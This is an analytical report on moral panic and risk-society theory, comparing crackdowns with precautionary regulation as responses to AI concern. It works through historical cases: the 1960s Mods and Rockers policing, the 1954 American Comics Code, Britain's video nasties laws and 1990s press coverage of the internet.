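# Precautionary regulation and crackdowns as responses to concern about AI

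## Two ways societies respond to a feared threat

A society's institutions can respond to a feared threat with a crackdown or with precautionary regulation. A crackdown finds, excludes or punishes people suspected of misconduct. Precautionary regulation places duties on those who make or run a technology before the feared harm has happened or anyone has proved it. Sociologists associate crackdowns with moral panics, in which a society overreacts to a perceived threat to its values. Precaution seems to belong with a different kind of worry, about hazards that industry and science produce.

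Concern about artificial intelligence has led to both precautionary regulation and crackdowns. Researchers have signed letters calling for a pause, and legislators have written safety rules for the developers of the most capable models. Legislators have also criminalized some uses of AI, and schools have punished students whom teachers suspected of using it. Some commentators, including several writing in 2026, call this concern a moral panic, while others call it a reasonable response to risk. People then treat the response as evidence about the concern, taking punishment as a sign of panic and technical standards as a sign of sober judgement.

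Garland, a sociologist of punishment, observed in 2008 that calling a reaction merely a moral panic had become a familiar move in any public conversation about social problems or risks. The charge is effective because it deflates the worry without engaging with it. Whether it is fair depends on what "moral panic" means, and on whether panics really lead to policing and risks lead to precaution.

### Cohen's vocabulary

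The standard account of moral panic comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examines how Britain reacted to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose seaside scuffles in the 1960s drew heavy policing. Cohen defines a moral panic as beginning when a condition, an episode or a group of people emerges as a threat to a society's values and interests. The mass media stereotype the threat. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, experts offer diagnoses, and people devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The trouble then fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. A panic may survive only in folklore, or it may change law and social policy.

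A folk devil is the person or group that a moral panic casts as the embodiment of the threat. Cohen describes folk devils as "visible reminders of what we should not be". In his introduction to the book's third edition (2002), he argues that a successful panic needs a soft target that is easy to denounce and has little power. He uses this to explain why the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom a group of white youths stabbed to death in London in 1993, never grew into a full moral panic. Public attention moved to the police, whose failures had helped the suspects escape conviction, and the police were able to deny or play down the criticism. A large technology company would make a poor folk devil for the same reason.

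A moral entrepreneur is someone who campaigns to make others see a behaviour as a threat and act on it. The idea comes from the American sociologist Howard Becker, who studied the campaign behind the Marijuana Tax Act and used the term "moral enterprise" for the work of adding to a society's moral code.

The last of Cohen's terms, control culture, comes from another sociologist, Edwin Lemert. Lemert used it for the laws, procedures and organisations through which a society helps, rehabilitates, punishes or manages people it treats as deviant. Cohen also includes officials' own explanations of misconduct, because these affect how they treat offenders. Officials who think a sexual offender is sick will try to cure him. If they picture the typical shoplifter as a harmless old woman, they will be slower to use formal sanctions.

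This is probably the best support in Cohen's book for treating a response as evidence, but the response is evidence of how the authorities see the offender, not of how large the danger is.

Later researchers tried to turn Cohen's description into a test. As Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, reports, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria in 1994:

- heightened concern about the behaviour of some group;
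- hostility towards that group;
- at least a minimum of agreement that the threat is real and serious;
- concern out of proportion to the objective harm;
- volatility, meaning that the panic erupts and subsides quickly.

None of these criteria specifies what the authorities do. A reaction could meet all five and lead to prison sentences, a public inquiry or little official action.

### Panics about real things

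When Cohen calls something a moral panic, he means that people have exaggerated the problem, compared either with more reliable evidence about it or with other, more serious problems. He writes in the 2002 introduction that the term does not imply that the thing does not exist or that the reaction rests on fantasy, although people often hear it as a claim that there is nothing to worry about. Critcher, looking back over 35 years of case studies, finds that some panics concerned an almost total fabrication, some inflated a minor problem, and some systematically distorted a major one.

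A critic who calls AI concern a panic therefore needs to compare the concern with the harm. Such comparisons are sometimes easy. Cohen imagines a country where the number of fake asylum seekers is known to be about 200 a year. Rudimentary social science is enough to show that anyone who says bogus claimants are flooding that country has exaggerated. He concedes, though, that statistics don't capture what an event symbolises or how much it frightens people. In *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, Rohloff and Wright (2010) also object that a scholar who sets out to expose an overreaction has already assumed that the reaction is misguided.

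Cohen wanted to encourage something like moral panics about atrocities and mass suffering, because he thought the press and public reacted far too little to them. He largely accepted that the term "moral panic" had earned its reputation as a tool for debunking, but he wanted sociologists to expose indifference as well as hysteria.

### Beck's risk society and Ungar's contrasts

Cohen's theory grew out of delinquency, drugs and youth culture, while the German sociologist Ulrich Beck started with pollution and radiation. "Risk society" is Beck's name for a society preoccupied with hazards that its own industry and science produce. Jackson and Everts (2010) quote his description of such hazards as "stowaways of normal consumption", which travel on wind and water through areas that people otherwise control strictly. Ordinary production creates these dangers even when nobody misbehaves. *Botched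 Ebola Vaccine Trials in Ghana*, a study of a media dispute over medical research, distinguishes a moral panic, in which values are under threat, from a risk society, in which the threat is a possible irreversible catastrophe.

In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar set the two ideas against each other in *Moral panic versus the risk society*. According to Cavanagh's *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007), he argued that the dynamics of risk had become more characteristic of public anxiety than the dynamics Cohen described. Cavanagh attributes several contrasts to him.

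The most important difference is where blame falls. A moral panic has a fixed villain, whereas in a risk dispute blame shifts from one institution to another and tends to settle on the routine practices of corporate bodies rather than on a deviant individual. Ungar calls this "roulette dynamics".

He also contrasts where the two kinds of alarm start. Moral panics tend to start with powerful groups, which define the problem and then press for a response. Alarm about risk more often starts at the grassroots, and the powerful may be the ones accused, as they were in the controversy over nuclear power. AI doesn't fit this contrast well, because AI researchers and executives have issued some of the best-known warnings.

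Moral panics rely on the claims of experts and officials about a familiar kind of wrongdoing, whereas in risk disputes the scientific claims contradict one another and no authority can settle them. Critcher's shorter summary of Ungar adds that moral panics were local and had apparently workable solutions, while the newer anxieties are global and have no definitive solution.

Ungar argues that nobody can verify a risk, because it lies in the future, and so it makes no sense to call concern about it exaggerated. If he is right, concern about a future AI catastrophe could not be a moral panic, because exaggerated concern is one of the defining criteria.

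This goes too far, because a forecast can be exaggerated even if the exaggeration is hard to demonstrate. Ungar is right that nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented disaster against a count of past cases, as one can with asylum claims. But the premises of a forecast can be wrong. Someone may extrapolate a trend carelessly, ignore evidence against it, or give a date that passes without the disaster. Cohen wrote in 2002 that extrapolations to the future are open to scrutiny, as are claims about the past. Critics of AI concern therefore cannot refute it by observing that the catastrophe has not yet happened, but they can challenge the forecasts behind it.

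Cavanagh herself, like Sean Hier in a 2003 reply to Ungar, doubts that panics and risks stay apart in practice.

### Where Cohen drew the line

In the same 2002 introduction, Cohen accepted that anxieties about nuclear, chemical and other technologies had partly replaced moral panics. He still kept the two categories separate because he thought political morality was "just about distinctive enough" to justify the distinction. He considered the scares over BSE (mad cow disease) and foot-and-mouth disease to be panics of a sort, but not *moral* panics.

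Cohen says the distinction will disappear only if people come to see risk analysis as primarily moral rather than technical, and so argue about the irresponsibility of taking the risk at all. He notes that some people think this has already happened. His example is HIV-AIDS, which plainly has an organic cause. Yet from the outset, people's ideas about who was at risk were tied to accusations of moral failure against homosexuals and other groups.

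He also describes how a technical argument can turn into a moral one. Suppose one assessment method finds the antidepressant Prozac safe and another finds it dangerous. The argument moves from the drug to the methods, then to the authority of the people who use them, and finally to their character and whether they have any right to speak. An argument about AI has made the same shift when participants stop discussing how likely an accident is and start discussing the motives of whoever gave the warning.

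Cohen weakens his own distinction between BSE and a moral panic by endorsing the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who held that people's acceptance of a risk depends on whom they hold responsible for it. Cohen remarks that allocating blame in this way is intrinsic to moral panics. On that view, nearly every serious dispute about risk has some moral content, and BSE differs from a moral panic only in degree.

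### Does panic lead to policing, and risk to precaution?

Ungar contrasts moral panics with risk disputes in terms of blame, the source of alarm, the state of knowledge and remedies. Neither Cavanagh nor Critcher credits him with also claiming that moral panics end in policing and risk disputes in precaution. That pairing is an inference from his work and Cohen's, and one half of it has much better support than the other.

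The support for the link between panic and policing is reasonably good. Critcher writes that a moral panic normally leads to a change in the law or in its enforcement. Rohloff and Wright, drawing on Goode and Ben-Yehuda, report that panics often end with a repressive and largely symbolic change in law, which reassures people that someone has done something. But there are exceptions. In the early 1980s, in what Critcher treats as a classic moral panic, American campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year. The two federal laws that followed were administrative and don't look much like a crackdown. One set up a national system for recording missing persons, and the other set up a national centre for missing and exploited children.

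The link between risk and precaution depends mostly on reasoning about blame. If people blame the routine practices of companies and agencies, there is no obvious culprit to arrest, and rules for organisations become the natural remedy. Beck also expected modern societies to have institutions of monitoring and protection. The reasoning is plausible, but it does not exclude punishment. *On Folk Devils, Moral Panics and New Wave Public Health* takes from Beck the idea that people can act to reduce their own risks, and that anyone who fails to do so becomes a "dangerous outsider". A society preoccupied with risk can evidently also produce folk devils.

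Ungar raised a separate problem with diagnosing a panic from its results. According to Hier's (2002) *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, researchers who lacked direct signs of public involvement, such as boycotts, protests or vigilante groups, had used media coverage and legislation as substitutes. But legislators and journalists are removed from the general public, so a law, whether harsh or careful, may reflect the calculations of the people who passed it more than widespread alarm. Hier finds Ungar's critique incomplete because it lacks a theory of how media and ideology work, but he concedes that researchers do habitually make this substitution.

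The form of a response, such as precautionary regulation or a crackdown, is weak evidence about whether the concern behind it is a panic. It may still be good evidence about whom the authorities hold responsible.

### Weak precaution, strong precaution and disclosure

Some forms of precaution demand much more than others. In its weak form, precaution means that uncertainty is no reason to wait. Governments accepted a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A regulator who follows the weak form may act on incomplete evidence but still has to make a case for acting.

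Under the strong form of precaution, the producer must show that a product is safe before selling it. Medicines are regulated roughly this way in many countries, where a company may not sell a new drug until trial evidence has satisfied a regulator. The weak form lets regulators restrict a product despite doubt about whether it is harmful, while the strong form treats that doubt as a reason to restrict it.

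Weak precaution removes one excuse for delaying action but leaves almost everything else open, including which measures to take and how much to spend on them. Strong precaution can stop a useful technology indefinitely, because no producer can prove the absence of every possible harm, and the people who would have benefited go without it. Much of the disagreement about rules for AI is about where between these two forms a law should fall.

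A disclosure rule differs from both precautionary regulation and a crackdown. It requires someone to publish or report something, but not to change or stop the activity, so a company that publishes alarming test results and carries on as before has fully complied. Disclosure rules are easy to mistake for precaution because they usually fall on producers and often apply before any harm occurs. They may lead to precaution later if a regulator or a buyer acts on the information.

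### Five questions for sorting responses

Neither Cohen nor Ungar supplies a scheme for classifying laws and penalties, so this report uses the five questions below to classify the cases in the following sections. The questions draw on Ungar's contrast about blame and on the distinctions about precaution, but no sociologist discussed here has proposed or tested them as a set.

1. **Who must change their conduct?** In a crackdown it is usually a user, a suspect or a protester. Precautionary regulation falls on those who make or run the technology.
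2. **By what instrument?** The possibilities include arrest, expulsion, a licence, a technical standard, a disclosure rule, a claim for damages and a voluntary promise. A promise that nobody can enforce should not count as a law, however strict its wording.
3. **Before or after harm?** A safety test comes before a product reaches the public, and a prosecution normally comes after an offence.
4. **Who carries the burden of proof?** In a criminal court the prosecution does. Strong precaution puts the burden on the producer. Crackdowns sometimes move it onto the suspect: Cohen records a proposal from 1964 that police should be able to stop gangs on the road and confiscate their vehicles, leaving the riders to prove that they were a harmless cycling club.
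5. **Where does blame settle?** It may fix on a type of person, come to rest on an institution, or keep moving.

A response to a threat may have only some features of precaution or a crackdown. For example, a government worried about speeding could respond to the same level of danger in four ways. It could send out patrols to fine drivers, which is a crackdown in every respect. It could require carmakers to fit speed limiters, which changes what producers do before a crash and shifts attention from reckless drivers to the design of cars. It could require carmakers to publish accident figures without changing their cars. Or it could let injured people sue the manufacturer, which places the duty on the producer, as precaution does, but makes the producer pay only after someone has proved harm.

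## The crackdown on the Mods and Rockers, 1964 to 1966

Cohen worked out how a control culture grows during a moral panic by following the response to the Mods and Rockers through three years of public holidays. He read the press coverage, attended court hearings and interviewed onlookers. He spent Easter 1966 on the beaches and in the clubs of Brighton, dressed more or less as a Mod. The response he describes was a crackdown in almost every respect, which makes it a useful baseline for judging less clear cases.

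### The trouble at the resorts

The first disturbance took place at Easter 1964 in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. It was cold and wet, the town offered young people little to do, and there were rumours that cafés and bars were refusing to serve them. Groups scuffled and threw stones, some broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police, who were unprepared and short of men, arrested 97 people but charged only 24, about a tenth of them with offences involving violence. The lesser charges included stealing half a pint of petrol and obtaining sevenpence of credit by fraud to buy an ice-cream.

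Almost every national newspaper led with the story. "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups" was the *Daily Telegraph*'s headline. Three more resorts had similar trouble at Whitsun, the late-spring holiday, and Hastings followed in August. Local authorities estimated the damage at the first four events:

| Event (1964) | Estimated damage | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Clacton, Easter | £513 | 97 |
| Brighton, Whitsun | £400 | 76 |
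| Margate, Whitsun | £250 | 64 |
| Bournemouth, Whitsun | £100 | 56 |

The recorded violence at Margate was little more than two stabbings, which were serious, and an incident in which a man was dropped on to a flower bed. Yet Margate had a reputation as one of the most violent of these weekends. Fifty deckchairs were broken, which the town's deputy publicity manager said was not many more than on an ordinary holiday weekend.

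The press also described the offenders as affluent gangs from London who had come to cause trouble. Cohen found no structured gangs. Most of the young people came by train or coach or hitchhiked, and many hoped to watch a fight rather than start one. In a survey of youths convicted at Margate, the average take-home pay was £11 a week, but newspapers kept repeating the story of a boy who had told the Margate magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque. He admitted three days later that he had no bank account, yet at a magistrates' conference in 1968 someone still cited him as proof that fines had no effect on such people.

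### Diffusion

Cohen identifies three common features of the control culture that formed around these events. He calls the first diffusion, meaning that the response spread outwards from the site of the trouble. Local police began working with neighbouring forces, and then Scotland Yard, the headquarters of London's police, and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, began coordinating the response. Royal Air Force planes carried police reinforcements. Patrols from the motoring organisations warned of scooters and motorcycles heading for the coast, and railway police turned back "potential troublemakers" before they arrived. At Hastings in August 1964, the chief constable trebled his strength with help from other forces. Flying in and feeding the London contingent cost the town £3,000.

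Calls for a Home Office inquiry began immediately after Clacton, and the problem reached Parliament partly because hoteliers and traders pressed for action. They feared losing summer income, although the evidence that they lost any is doubtful. Hastings had 6,000 more visitors by train that August than the year before. Publicity might frighten families away, and the mayor of Margate complained that newspapers had made far too much of "a comparatively few witless hooligans". But the government was unlikely to act on a purely local nuisance, and a local explanation would have invited questions about how little the resorts offered young people.

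The response spread to new targets. A few weeks before Clacton, Brighton's chief constable had said that the beatniks who slept on the beach were "no nuisance at all". By 1965 hoteliers in Bournemouth and Great Yarmouth wanted beatniks banned from their towns, and police in Brighton were rounding up 15-year-old girls who slept on the beach and calling their parents to fetch them.

### Escalation

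The response also grew in force and severity, which Cohen calls escalation. Over the four holiday weekends from Easter 1965 to Easter 1966, Brighton paid £17,000 in police overtime, £13,000 more than it would normally have spent. The extra spending was more than thirty times the cost of the damage done in the town at Whitsun 1964. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because heavy policing may have prevented damage and broken property was not the only harm. The later spending is harder to defend, because the police kept mounting operations on the same scale after the trouble was clearly dying out.

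Sentences became harsher too. At Margate the magistrates, the local justices who try minor offences, imposed 36 fines of £50 or £75, at least four weeks' pay for the average offender in the survey. Only eight of their 46 sentences were custodial. At Hastings, less than three months later, 27 of the 40 defendants whose cases Cohen could trace went to prison or to a detention centre for young offenders.

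The Hastings defendants may have behaved worse, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Fifteen of the 23 people charged there with threatening or abusive behaviour went to a detention centre. Even if all eight custodial sentences at Margate had gone to the 37 people charged with threatening behaviour alone, the rate would have been about one in five.

The authorities justified these measures by their beliefs about the offenders. If the youths were vicious and rich, ordinary fines would not deter them, and if the trouble was certain to spread, the authorities had to act before it did. The chairman of the Hastings magistrates said openly that some of the offences might not seem very serious in themselves, but he punished them severely because they formed part of a "cumulative series of events" that had spoiled the holidays of thousands and hurt local trade. He was therefore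 punishing defendants for the whole disturbance as well as for their own offences.

It would have been hard for any outcome to count against this policy. The authorities took a quiet weekend as proof that harsh sentences worked. When a weekend was noisy, they either played it down or used it to argue for harsher sentences.

### Innovation

Cohen uses "innovation" to mean either disregarding the accepted limits on what the authorities may do or changing those limits by law. The police often disregarded the limits. In Southend they confiscated leather belts from young men they suspected, and the chief constable said that keeping their trousers up was "their problem entirely". At Whitsun 1964, Brighton police marched all the Mods and Rockers they could find near the beach to the railway station. Anyone with long hair or jeans then had to convince an officer that he lived locally before he could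 leave the station. Two years later the police put "No Waiting" signs in front of legally parked cars, woke the young people asleep inside and told them to move on.

Cohen thinks police overreaction peaked in Brighton at Easter 1965, when officers made more than 110 arrests. The great majority were for obstructing the police or for threatening behaviour, offences that he thinks the policing directly or indirectly provoked. Very few involved damage, personal violence or drugs, and the only offensive weapon was a steel-toothed comb.

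Part of Cohen's evidence comes from people with a grievance, including nine who wrote to the National Council for Civil Liberties alleging wrongful arrest. The Brighton police disputed some of what the council said about conditions in the cells. But Cohen saw three similar arrests himself, and at least three of the nine complaints led to successful appeals. At least fifteen other cases also led to successful appeals, some over wrongful arrest and some over excessive sentences.

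The Brighton magistrates went further and used remand, which is custody before trial, as a punishment. Their chairman announced that he would not consider bail whatever surety anyone offered. A police inspector told the court that justice would not be done if the boys went free, which is not a legal ground for refusing bail. Two juveniles spent eleven days in Lewes Prison before the court fined them £5 each for obstruction. In another case the magistrates remanded a boy for a further week, then cut the remand to four days because the constable he had allegedly obstructed was about to go on leave. A senior magistrate from another area told Cohen that remanding people for more than a week was "rather naughty" and not strictly legal, but a good idea.

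Many people wanted more innovation of this kind. Cohen analysed 300 statements made after the Margate disturbances about what to do about the Mods and Rockers. Of these, 160 proposed nothing specific, and four-fifths of that group just wanted the authorities to be tougher. Of the 140 specific proposals, 28 per cent called for more police powers, including road blocks, tear gas, dogs and fire hoses. The next largest category was corporal punishment, with 14 per cent.

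Those statements came from the press and may not represent the wider public. Cohen surveyed 133 magistrates, headmasters, doctors, social workers and other influential people in a London borough. The measure they favoured most was making offenders pay for the damage, and on average they leaned slightly against corporal punishment.

### What Parliament did

Local campaigners wanted the law to allow harsher punishments. In one resort, which Cohen calls Seatown, the council voted by about forty to ten to ask the government for a scheme of enforced labour. In another, a hotel owner called a public meeting that drew some 400 people, where the most popular suggestion was to bring back the birch. The owner also favoured a ball and chain. Neither campaign changed the law, and the committee formed at the public meeting soon fell apart.

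Two laws are usually linked to the disturbances. Critcher writes that the episode strengthened a drugs law already on its way through Parliament and led directly to another on criminal damage. The link with the drugs law is weak. The government published its Drugs (Prevention of Misuse) Bill on 31 March 1964, two days after Easter Sunday, and must have drafted it earlier. Cohen shows only that newspapers presented the bill as a result of Clacton and that its supporters used the image of drug-crazed youths to defend it. He found little evidence of much drug use at Clacton.

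The Malicious Damage Act is a better example. In April the Home Secretary, Henry Brooke, told the House of Commons that some reports of Clacton were greatly exaggerated and that existing penalties for vandalism were adequate. After Whitsun he changed his mind about the penalties. He rejected calls for corporal punishment and for confiscating vehicles, but introduced a bill to raise the maximum fine in magistrates' courts from £20 to £100 and clarify their power to order compensation. The Act took effect on 31 July, in time for the August holiday, as he had wanted.

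Brooke said he also meant the bill to reassure the "long-suffering public". During the debate, two members for seaside constituencies said their towns had suffered very little damage. Cohen concludes that the Act was largely a ritual, in which Parliament condemned vandalism because it was an easy target. That seems fair, but the Act was mild. The harshest parts of the crackdown came from police and magistrates stretching the powers they already had.

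David, Rohloff and colleagues observe in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that Cohen's study started a trend among researchers of counting a panic as successful if it led to new laws, extended old ones or produced tougher enforcement. If researchers identify panics partly by the crackdowns that follow, they will naturally find that panics end in crackdowns.

### Was the response out of proportion?

Critcher reports that Goode and Ben-Yehuda look for disproportion in exaggerated or invented statistics and in a refusal to acknowledge other activities that do as much harm. The press coverage of the resorts easily meets the first test. It is harder to show that the punishments were excessive, and some critics doubt that anyone can measure this.

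*On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) describes two objections to claims that the public has overreacted. In 1986, the criminologist P. J. Waddington criticized a well-known study of the British alarm over mugging, disputing its reading of the robbery statistics and its view of the appropriate moral response to violent crime. The cultural critic Simon Watney argued more broadly that a sociologist who finds an overreaction has compared the reaction only with his own picture of events, and has no better access to reality than anyone else.

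Garland rejects the second objection on questions of fact, since researchers can count offences and estimate damage. He accepts that people will continue to disagree about how wrong an act is. He also observes that sociologists rarely diagnose a moral panic when they share the underlying moral concern. His example is Philip Jenkins, who set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet but ended up trying to warn people about the problem.

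Cohen replied to such critics in 2002. He agreed that demanding a universal measure is in tension with admitting that people construct the measure. But he thought the objection succeeds only if people have nothing to appeal to beyond individual moral opinions. Someone already committed to an external goal, such as human rights or social justice, can use it to judge one panic as worse than another. And some factual claims, like those in his asylum example, are easy to check.

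His own case offers a further standard, the law, which he does not mention in that reply. Much of what he calls innovation was excessive under legal rules that limit the grounds for refusing bail and require evidence of an offence before a conviction. An appeal court overturned a conviction from Brighton, and its decision did not depend on a sociologist's sympathy for Mods. The standard has limits, because a severe sentence may be legal. In one appeal from Brighton, a judge released a school prefect from a three-month detention sentence but said that the magistrates had been right to impose it as a deterrent.

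The response can also distort the evidence about the threat. If policing provoked most of the arrests at Brighton, then the number of arrests is weak evidence of how dangerous the crowd was. David and colleagues discuss the sociologist Jock Young's more troubling suggestion that people treated as folk devils may start to behave like them, so that an excessive reaction becomes proportionate. Cohen argued in 1972 that something like this had happened at the resorts, but thirty years later he called it the weakest link in his book. Even in 1972 he conceded that harassment may have worked as intended, and that some young people stopped coming because it was no longer worth the trouble.

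### Precaution and the five questions

Cohen writes that people who regard a situation as catastrophic and likely to recur will feel justified in taking "elaborate and excessive precautionary measures". He is describing the crackdown, in which police stopped scooters, searched people who were sleeping and turned passengers back from the coast to prevent trouble before it happened. A measure that is taken early and called precautionary can therefore be either precautionary regulation or a crackdown.

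The clearest difference is who had to change their conduct. At the resorts it was young people, including many who had done nothing and some who were neither Mods nor Rockers. Hardly anyone proposed duties for a business or an institution. The main exception was the idea of cutting out all publicity, which made up 7 per cent of specific proposals and would have put the burden on newspapers and broadcasters. The measures were typical of a crackdown: arrest, confiscation, expulsion from town, fines and custody.

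The prosecution formally kept the burden of proof, but in practice it often shifted to the defendants. A boy in jeans had to show that he lived in Brighton, and a boy on remand spent time in custody before anyone had proved the charge against him. At Margate 36 of the 44 defendants pleaded guilty, and Cohen notes that many did so on police "advice" or because they believed that pleading not guilty would bring a heavier sentence.

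People came to blame the disorder on a type of person whom the police could recognise by his hair, clothes or scooter. They agreed less about who was at fault for failing to stop it. Local people mostly excused the police and the courts, whose powers they thought were too limited, and blamed the government instead.

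## Earlier scares that mixed the two responses

At the seaside resorts, people blamed the young, whom the police could easily find and arrest. Scares about comics, films and websites are harder to classify, because a company makes or supplies the thing people fear. Cohen lists comics and "video nasties" among the media that have set off moral panics, but both scares ended in rules for an industry, the response people associate with technological risk.

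### American comics and the code of 1954

Monthly circulation of comic books in the United States rose from 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953, according to an estimate in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). About a fifth of the comics published in the spring of 1954 dealt with crime or horror. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham had campaigned for years against such comics because he thought they helped make children delinquent. In a Gallup poll of November 1954, 70 per cent of respondents put part of the blame for teenage crime on comic books.

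Opinion against comics was stronger than the evidence. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York in April and June 1954 and concluded that most of the experts thought crime and horror comics might harm children who were already disturbed or delinquent. It called for more research. Charles Murphy, the New York magistrate whom the publishers later hired to censor their comics, said that in nine years on the bench he had never known anyone involved in a case to blame comics for a youngster's misdeeds.

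The subcommittee looked along the supply chain for someone to hold responsible. Newsdealers stocked up to 1,000 titles and had no time to read them. The roughly 1,350 wholesalers were too numerous to act as censors, and a printer might see only the covers. The 13 national distributors were better placed, since they often advanced money to publishers, but the subcommittee placed primary responsibility on the publishers. It also criticized the Child Study Association of America, which reviewed comics for parents while taking donations from a comics publisher. This looks much more like the risk disputes Ungar describes, in which institutions pass blame to one another, than like the hunt for Mods.

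The scare still had a convenient villain in William Gaines, who published some of the most gruesome titles under the name EC and had printed a page suggesting that people who complained about comics might be communist dupes. Hardly anyone wanted to punish young people for reading comics, because they were supposed to be the victims.

The subcommittee also reasoned much as a precautionary regulator would. It rejected government censorship but argued that children would not benefit from "postponing all precautionary measures" until research had settled how comics affected them. It denied that an industry may sell whatever nobody has proved harmful, and it wanted publishers' standards to remove anything *potentially* detrimental. The senators were recommending something close to the strong form of precaution during a moral panic.

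Gaines himself started the process that led to the new rules. According to Steven Mitchell's *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013), Gaines called other publishers together after the hearings and proposed an association that would study whether comics caused delinquency and head off legislation. The nine publishers present voted first to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have ended his best-selling comics, and he walked out.

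The others formed the Comics Magazine Association of America in September 1954 and announced the 41 provisions of the Comics Code in October. Good had to triumph over evil in every story. Artists could not show police officers or judges in a way that encouraged disrespect, and no title could contain "horror" or "terror". Murphy and five reviewers checked the artwork before publication. In their first few months they went through 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and had publishers replace 5,656 panels, most often to change how artists had drawn women.

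No federal law required publishers to follow the code, but small ones had little choice. Mitchell records that distributors refused to carry EC's comics without the seal of approval. Gaines dropped his horror and crime titles and reluctantly joined the association near the end of 1954. He fought with Murphy for ten months, then gave up comics for magazines. Dell, the largest publisher, could stay out of the association and print its own "Pledge to Parents" instead.

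An earlier code shows how much this pressure mattered. In 1948, 12 publishers responsible for about a third of the comics then on sale adopted six rules and a seal. Members left, and by 1950 their association had stopped reviewing anything, though the remaining publishers kept printing the seal. By December 1954, 28 of the 31 publishers had joined the new association.

Legislators meanwhile passed criminal laws. By July 1955 New York and twelve other states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale to adults. Under the New York law, publishing a comic devoted to such subjects could bring a year in prison and a $500 fine. Criminal penalties are a tool of crackdowns, but these applied to the people who made and sold comics.

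Canada had tried the same approach in 1949, when Parliament made it an offence to print, publish or sell a crime comic. A Canadian member of parliament told the Senate subcommittee that the comics nearly vanished within about a year and then gradually returned. Most of the big publishers were in the United States, where Canadian prosecutors could not reach them, and the public had stopped watching the newsstands.

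The American comic book industry shrank after 1954. Mitchell gives 364 titles in July 1954 and 293 in May 1956, a fall of about a fifth. The trade journal *Printers' Ink* put monthly sales at 90 million copies in 1953, 50 million in July 1955 and roughly 40 million by the end of that year. But the Senate subcommittee listed 676 titles for the spring of 1954 and had a much lower sales figure for 1953, so nobody seems to have known the size of the market.

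It is also unclear how much of the decline the code caused. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, bad publicity was already hurting sales when publishers adopted the code.

The seal was also an unreliable guide to which comics worried parents. In 1956 a citizens' committee in Cincinnati objected to material in 105 of 203 comics with the seal, but in only 10 of 65 without it. The most likely explanation is that the comics without a seal included Dell's, which had never published crime or horror. Wertham thought the code was a publicity stunt. A public relations man who had advised the industry more or less agreed, saying that publishers had solved their problem without facing the social questions their business raised. The code nevertheless lasted until 2011.

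### "Video nasties" and the Video Recordings Act

In early 1980s Britain, distributors could release films on videocassette without submitting them to the cinema censors. Newspapers gave the name "video nasties" to gory horror films that children were supposedly watching at home. As with comics, children were seen as the victims, and the blame fell on the people who supplied the tapes.

The first response was a crackdown. Police seized tapes from shops and distributors, and prosecutors brought cases under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who oversaw criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, drew up a list of films that might be obscene. Over time, 72 titles appeared on the list, and prosecutors won cases over 39 of them. But obscenity is a vague standard, and courts in different towns could disagree about the same film, so a shopkeeper could not be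 sure in advance which tapes were legal.

Parliament then passed the Video Recordings Act 1984, which made it an offence to supply most videos unless the British Board of Film Classification had classified them. The maximum fine was £20,000. Some categories, such as educational and sports videos, were generally exempt. A distributor now had to obtain approval before selling a film, whereas under the obscenity law a prosecutor had to prove a case afterwards. In timing and burden of proof, the Act resembles the licensing of medicines more than the policing of a beach.

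K D (2026), a critic of such laws, argues in *Moral Panic to Permanent Law* that laws drafted in a panic outlive it, citing comics and videos as examples. The Video Recordings Act is a good example. In 2009 the government discovered that its predecessors had never notified the European Commission of the Act, as European law required, so it could not enforce the classification rules. Parliament re-enacted them within months, although hardly anyone was still alarmed about video nasties.

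K D is less reliable on the damage. It says the Comics Code put hundreds of independent publishers out of business, but the Senate subcommittee counted only 112 comics corporations in the country. It also describes classification under the Video Recordings Act as government classification, though the Board is not a government department. The essay claims that the Act spared the major studios and fell hardest on independent, foreign and queer cinema, but gives no figures on which films suffered. Smaller distributors may well have suffered more, since they had to pay for classification out of much smaller sales.

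The scare returned in 1993, after two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger. The trial judge said that violent videos might partly explain the murder. According to Cohen, it soon became accepted as fact that the father of one of the boys had recently rented the horror film *Child's Play 3*. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Four months later, a senior police officer disclosed that checks on the families' homes and rental records had found neither that film nor anything like it.

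The story about the film was false, but Parliament still amended the Video Recordings Act after the scare, in 1994. The amendment required the Board, an industry regulator, to pay special regard to the harm that a film might do to viewers or, through their behaviour, to society.

### British newspapers and the internet, 1995 to 2000

Cavanagh used British press coverage of the internet between 1995 and 2000 to test a possible defence of Ungar, that comics and videos were panics of an old type and newer technologies produce a different kind of alarm. Newspapers feared that the internet would spread pornography and lead paedophiles to children, and they worried about addiction, bomb-making instructions and the decline of monogamy. For each of Ungar's contrasts, she asked which side the coverage fell on.

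She first examined whom the coverage blamed. It often placed the main blame on someone other than its obvious folk devil, the paedophile lurking in a chatroom. In August 1996 *The Observer* published a "Campaign to Clean Up the Internet" that identified two people as "key links in the international paedophile chain". One was a director of an internet access company, and the other provided a service that, according to the paper, helped abusers avoid detection. Four days later *The Telegraph* complained about countries that allowed child pornography to circulate and called on political leaders to accept responsibility beyond their own borders.

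Cavanagh explains how the two kinds of blame fit together. Newspapers tended to present the paedophile as ill rather than evil, almost as a force of nature. If such people will always exist, each crime is a failure by whoever should have prevented it, so the folk devil strengthened the case against service providers and the state. She sees a similar shift after the Soham murder trial. Once a school caretaker had been convicted of killing two girls, public inquiries turned to how he had got his job.

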